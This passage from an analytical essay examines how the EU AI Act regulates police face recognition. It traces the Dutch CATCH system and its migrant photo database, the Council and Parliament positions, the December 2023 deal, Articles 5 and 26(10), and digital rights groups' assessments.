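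By December 2024, Van Weel was telling parliament that the police used only CATCH and that he knew of no current experiments. He defended the legal basis in more detail, writing that the Police Data Act allows the police to compare data automatically and does not exclude comparing faces by their biometric features. The act also requires that the use of such sensitive data be unavoidable for the purpose. This is a plausible basis for comparing one suspect's face with arrest photographs, but it would be a poor one for searching a month of street footage, because people reading the law could not tell that the police might do so. Van Weel said that his ministry was considering a firmer legal basis for the existing use.

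### The migrant database

The government eventually gave up its legal defence of the other half of CATCH. The immigration authorities photograph migrants to establish their identity. After the Paris attacks of 2015, the government decided to make all these photographs available for criminal investigations and copied them into a separate database that the police can search with the CATCH software. People don't have to be suspected of anything to be in the database, and they include expats, asylum seekers and foreign students, according to Utrecht University's *Expats, asylum seekers and foreign students in biometric police database*.

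Van Weel, by then the minister responsible for migration, reported on the database in December 2025, after criticism from the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation. In Directoraat-Generaal Migratie's *Verkenning technische inrichting CATCH-vreemdelingen* (2025), he acknowledged that copying every migrant's photograph was unnecessary and disproportionate, and had no legal basis. The law allowed the authorities to give the police photographs for an investigation, but it was not clear enough to justify a second database covering every migrant.

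This is a better example of function creep than the ones Houwing gave in 2020, because it involves face recognition and the government conceded the point. It also weakens the Commission's claim that existing law was enough for recorded images, because the police had been using this database for years even though the law prohibited it.

Van Weel did not close the police database. The police search it fairly rarely and need an investigating judge's permission, but they have used it to identify suspects in serious crimes as well as victims, and they told him they had no alternative. He proposed to study whether faces could be compared inside the immigration register, with the police receiving data only in individual cases. That would remove the duplicate database, but the software would still search the faces of millions of people who are not suspects. In May 2026 the police database was still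 in use and held eight million photographs, according to Vrij Nederland's *Overheid schendt eigen wet en verzamelt miljoenen pasfoto's* (2026).

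## What did Parliament win and lose, and how did Bits of Freedom judge the final law?

The AI Act needed the approval of both the member states and the European Parliament. The member states wanted wider exceptions to the Commission's draft ban on live identification, while Parliament wanted no exceptions and also wanted to restrict searches of recorded images.

### What the member states asked for

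The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the position that went to ministers that December, kept the ban on live use by the police but widened two of the three exceptions. It dropped the Commission's requirement that a threat to life or physical safety be "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. It also extended the Commission's exception for suspects to any "natural person" whom the police needed to find or identify for a criminal investigation, which, as worded, included witnesses. Each country could also add offences outside the European Arrest Warrant list if they carried a maximum sentence of at least five years.

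EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) accuses the Council of expanding the exceptions and weakening the safeguards. The first charge is right, but the second is only partly right. In an emergency, the Commission would have let the police request authorisation after they had finished using the system. The Council wanted them to request it while the system was still running and to switch it off at once if authorisation was refused. But the Council also defined real-time identification as instantaneous or "near instantaneous", without the Commission's explicit mention of short delays, which might have made the ban easier to avoid.

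The Council justified the exceptions by saying that live use was strictly necessary for these purposes and that police needed some flexibility in using AI. In 2021, Dutch ministers had made a similar case against a total ban. The member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously to send the text to ministers, but according to EDRi, Austria and Germany openly disagreed with the wide use it allowed.

### What Parliament voted for

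On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live identification in public space by anyone, police or private, without exceptions. It also voted to ban retrospective identification, except by police with a judge's permission. Pingen (2023), in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, notes that this exception covered only serious crimes.

The amendment in the European Parliament's *AI act* defined serious crimes as those listed in one of the EU's founding treaties. That list includes terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime, but not ordinary murder. On a literal reading, Dutch police could have used CATCH to identify a money launderer but not a man who had killed his neighbour. Parliament can hardly have wanted that, and governments had good reason to object.

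Bits of Freedom and EDRi had both wanted a complete ban on retrospective identification, and EDRi was disappointed by the exception for police. But Parliament gave the campaigners nearly everything they had asked for on live identification.

Parliament's majority for this was smaller than its majority for the whole text. Of its 705 members, 499 supported the whole text, but separate votes on several of the biometric provisions were decided by majorities of between 38 and 94, according to EDRi. A switch by about 20 members could have reversed the closest of these votes. The centre-right European People's Party tried to remove or soften the bans on face recognition and failed. Members who wanted to extend the bans to software that profiles people's behaviour, such as France was planning for the 2024 Olympics, lost by 27 votes.

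| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the live ban binds | Police | Police | Everyone | Police |
| Exceptions for live use | Victims, threats, suspects | Victims, wider range of threats, anyone sought in an investigation | None | Victims and missing people, threats, suspects |
| Offences that justify a live search | 32 categories, maximum sentence of at least 3 years | The same, plus others chosen nationally with at least 5 years | None | 16 categories, at least 4 years |
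| Authorisation for live use | In advance; in emergencies, during or after use | In advance; in emergencies, during use | None possible | In advance; in emergencies, requested within 24 hours |
| Recorded images | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, except for police investigating serious crimes with a judge's prior permission | Allowed as high-risk; some police searches need authorisation |

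### The December 2023 deal

During the trilogues, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited police use of live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere. When the last round of talks ended just before midnight on 8 December 2023, Parliament had given up its total ban on live identification and its ban on retrospective identification.

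In return, Parliament kept parts of its other prohibitions. The final Act bans software that builds face databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras, close to what Bits of Freedom asked for in 2021. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and some forms of biometric categorisation and predictive policing. Parliament wanted the emotion recognition ban to cover police and border authorities as well, but lost that too. Because the talks were closed, outsiders can't tell which concessions were traded for which.

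Parliament also obtained tighter conditions for live use than either the Commission or the Council had offered. These conditions are the main reason its negotiators could present the deal as a success.

### When may police use live identification?

The final wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, keeps three exceptions. The first now covers specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people of any age. It no longer includes the phrase "potential victims", which Bits of Freedom had criticised as vague.

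The second exception again requires a threat to life or physical safety to be imminent, and it no longer includes the Council's reference to infrastructure. But the threat of a terrorist attack only has to be "genuine and foreseeable". A government that considers an attack on a Christmas market foreseeable every December could ask to scan the visitors all month. A judge would still have to find this strictly necessary, but such a request would be much harder to make if the attack had to be imminent.

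The third exception, for suspects, applies to 16 categories of offence instead of 32, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list no longer includes fraud, product piracy and stolen vehicles, but it does include environmental crime. EDRi had ridiculed the Commission's draft for allowing cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants. A country that punishes such smuggling severely enough could still authorise a search for the smugglers.

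Article 5(2) permits live use only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. Before a judge can authorise it, the police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it afterwards. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) points out that the police enter limited information in a section of the database that the public cannot see.

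Under Article 5(3), a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding must authorise each use in advance and limit its time, place and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. According to the recital quoted by DATUREX (2024), this includes the images the system captured and the matches it produced, but not material the police lawfully obtained under other legislation. Ordinary security footage of the same crowd could therefore presumably be kept. The police also may not take a decision that harms someone legally based on the system's output alone.

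This improves on the Commission's draft, which set no deadline and required no deletion. But the police could still scan many people without authorisation. If they switch on the cameras at a station with 100,000 daily visitors and wait until the last hour before the deadline to request authorisation, they may have scanned nearly all of those people before a judge sees the request.

Under Articles 5(4), 5(6) and 5(7), the police must report every use to the national data protection authority and the regulator responsible for AI products. Those bodies report to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The reports should show if a country's judges approve hundreds of searches, but they might not show if the police carried out most of them at the same station. Article 5 does not limit the total number of searches.

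The most important safeguard, in Article 5(5), is that the exceptions have no effect in a country until it passes a law adopting them. Without such a law, the police may not use live identification in public, even to look for a kidnapped child. This safeguard was already in the Commission's draft, and the final text adds that countries may set stricter rules.

### Did negotiators weaken the rule on recorded images after the deal?

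Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) opens with the general ones, such as following the instructions and assigning trained people to oversee the system. Paragraph 10 adds special rules for police searches of recorded images.

Police searching for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They don't need permission for the first identification of a potential suspect, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The paragraph also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a specific missing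 person.

Svenja Hahn, a German MEP in the liberal Renew group, objected that this change let police use retrospective face recognition without a court's approval. She says in Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* that the change was not part of the agreement reached in early December. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP, complained in his *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that the negotiators had announced a limit to serious offences, which had since been dropped.

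Breyer was right about retrospective searches. The European Parliament said in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its press release announcing the deal, that police would search recorded images only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights organisation, understood the deal the same way. But the final text refers to a criminal offence of any kind.

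Hahn's charge is harder to confirm in full. Police need permission from a court or an administrative authority to trace a known suspect, but not to identify an unknown person from their face. It is unclear whether this exemption contradicted the December deal, because the negotiators had agreed on the main points and left the details to officials. The European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* (2024) warned at the time that many of those details still had to be worked out.

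The exemption is easier to defend than the missing limit to serious crimes. It fits an ordinary CATCH search, and it makes sense to require permission only for the more intrusive practice of tracing a known person through stored footage. But without a limit to serious crimes, police could ask to trace a suspected shoplifter this way, subject only to the general tests of necessity and proportionality.

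The duty to ask permission may not cover a search for a journalist's source who is not a suspect, because it applies to searches for people suspected or convicted of an offence. If the police want to find out whom a journalist met, and can link the search to a criminal leak, the paragraph doesn't clearly require them to ask anyone. Data protection law would still apply, but the exposure of journalists' sources was one of the harms that Bits of Freedom had described to MEPs in 2022.

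### What Bits of Freedom said

Bits of Freedom signed an open letter on 8 December 2023, before negotiators reached a deal. The letter, in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators don't trade our rights*, warned that the Council's proposals would give police "a green light" to use discriminatory AI tools and enable mass surveillance. The next day, Bits of Freedom responded to the deal itself in a post whose title translates as "The AI regulation is here, but we are sceptical".

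A coalition of organisations published a fuller assessment in April 2024, to which Nadia Benaissa contributed for Bits of Freedom. The coalition welcomed the partial bans as "an important signal" that the EU was prepared to draw red lines. But it argued that their loopholes could instead signal that some biometric mass surveillance is legitimate. It said the Act "paves the way to legalise" some live face recognition for the first time in the EU, that the safeguards for recorded images were weak, and that governments could avoid the rules by invoking national security.

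By August 2025, Bits of Freedom's tone was calmer. It wrote in *Halfway through the Implementation of the AI Regulation?* (2025) that biometric identification in public spaces was now prohibited, "at least in principle", with more exceptions than it would prefer. This overstates the ban, which covers only live identification by or for the police.

None of these texts carries Houwing's name, and no comment by her on Parliament's position or the December deal has been found. The coalition's assessment mentions systems that treat people as "walking bar-codes". She had used that image in 2020, but campaigners across Europe had adopted it by the time the assessment was published.

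### Does the Act legitimise what it was meant to ban?

Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who announced the deal, denied that it had loopholes, according to *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023) by Access Now, a digital rights organisation. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* describes leading MEPs assuring their colleagues that they had ruled out biometric mass surveillance. The Reclaim Your Face coalition replied that the Act would leave most of it legal and, for the first time in the EU, set conditions for using it. Access Now called the result a "guidebook" for a technology that should have no place in a democracy.

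The claim that the Act legalises live face recognition goes too far legally, because the Act is not itself a legal basis for the police to process anyone's face. It also stops national law from authorising the police to use live identification for purposes outside Article 5, which was possible before. The coalition's similar complaint about recorded images has the same weakness. It said that mere suspicion of any crime would be a lower threshold than in existing data protection law, but Article 26(10) leaves that law in force, so a search that was unlawful before the Act should still be unlawful.

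The political version of the claim is more convincing. Governments can now point to purposes that the EU has approved, which is what Houwing feared in 2020 would follow from limited rules. There is at least one sign of this in Belgium, where a bill before the Chamber of Representatives would permit live identification and is presented as implementing Article 5(5). The Act's exceptions have clearly given the politicians behind it a model, but one bill doesn't show that the technology will spread, and without the Act they might have proposed something broader.

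The national security objection also has some substance. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service could scan a crowd without following Article 5. The coalition called this "a largely digital rights-free zone", but the European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions still apply. However, they contain nothing as specific as a 24-hour deadline or a duty to register.

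### The ban in practice

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, as Holla's *AI Act explained* (2025) notes. Six weeks later Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine the participants.

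Identifying the marchers live would have violated Article 5, because attending a banned march is a petty offence, far below the four-year threshold, and none of the other exceptions fits. But if the police photographed the crowd and compared the faces the next day, Article 5 would not apply. The difference matters little to somebody deciding whether to march, since the fine is the same. The Hungarian case therefore supports Bits of Freedom's argument about recorded images better than its claim that the exceptions legitimise live use. Parliament's 2023 text would have forbidden both methods.

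No Dutch law authorising live identification under Article 5(5) had come to light by late 2026. Unless one exists, the Dutch police may not use live identification at all, which is what Bits of Freedom wanted for them. A future government could change this with an ordinary act of parliament.

The rules for recorded images will apply later. In August 2025 Bits of Freedom reported that the Commission had ruled out delaying the Act, but in 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay in their *Digitale omnibus inzake AI*. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. These should include Article 26(10). The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. Until the new rules apply, national law and the Law Enforcement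 Directive limit how Dutch police search recorded images, as they did before the AI Act.
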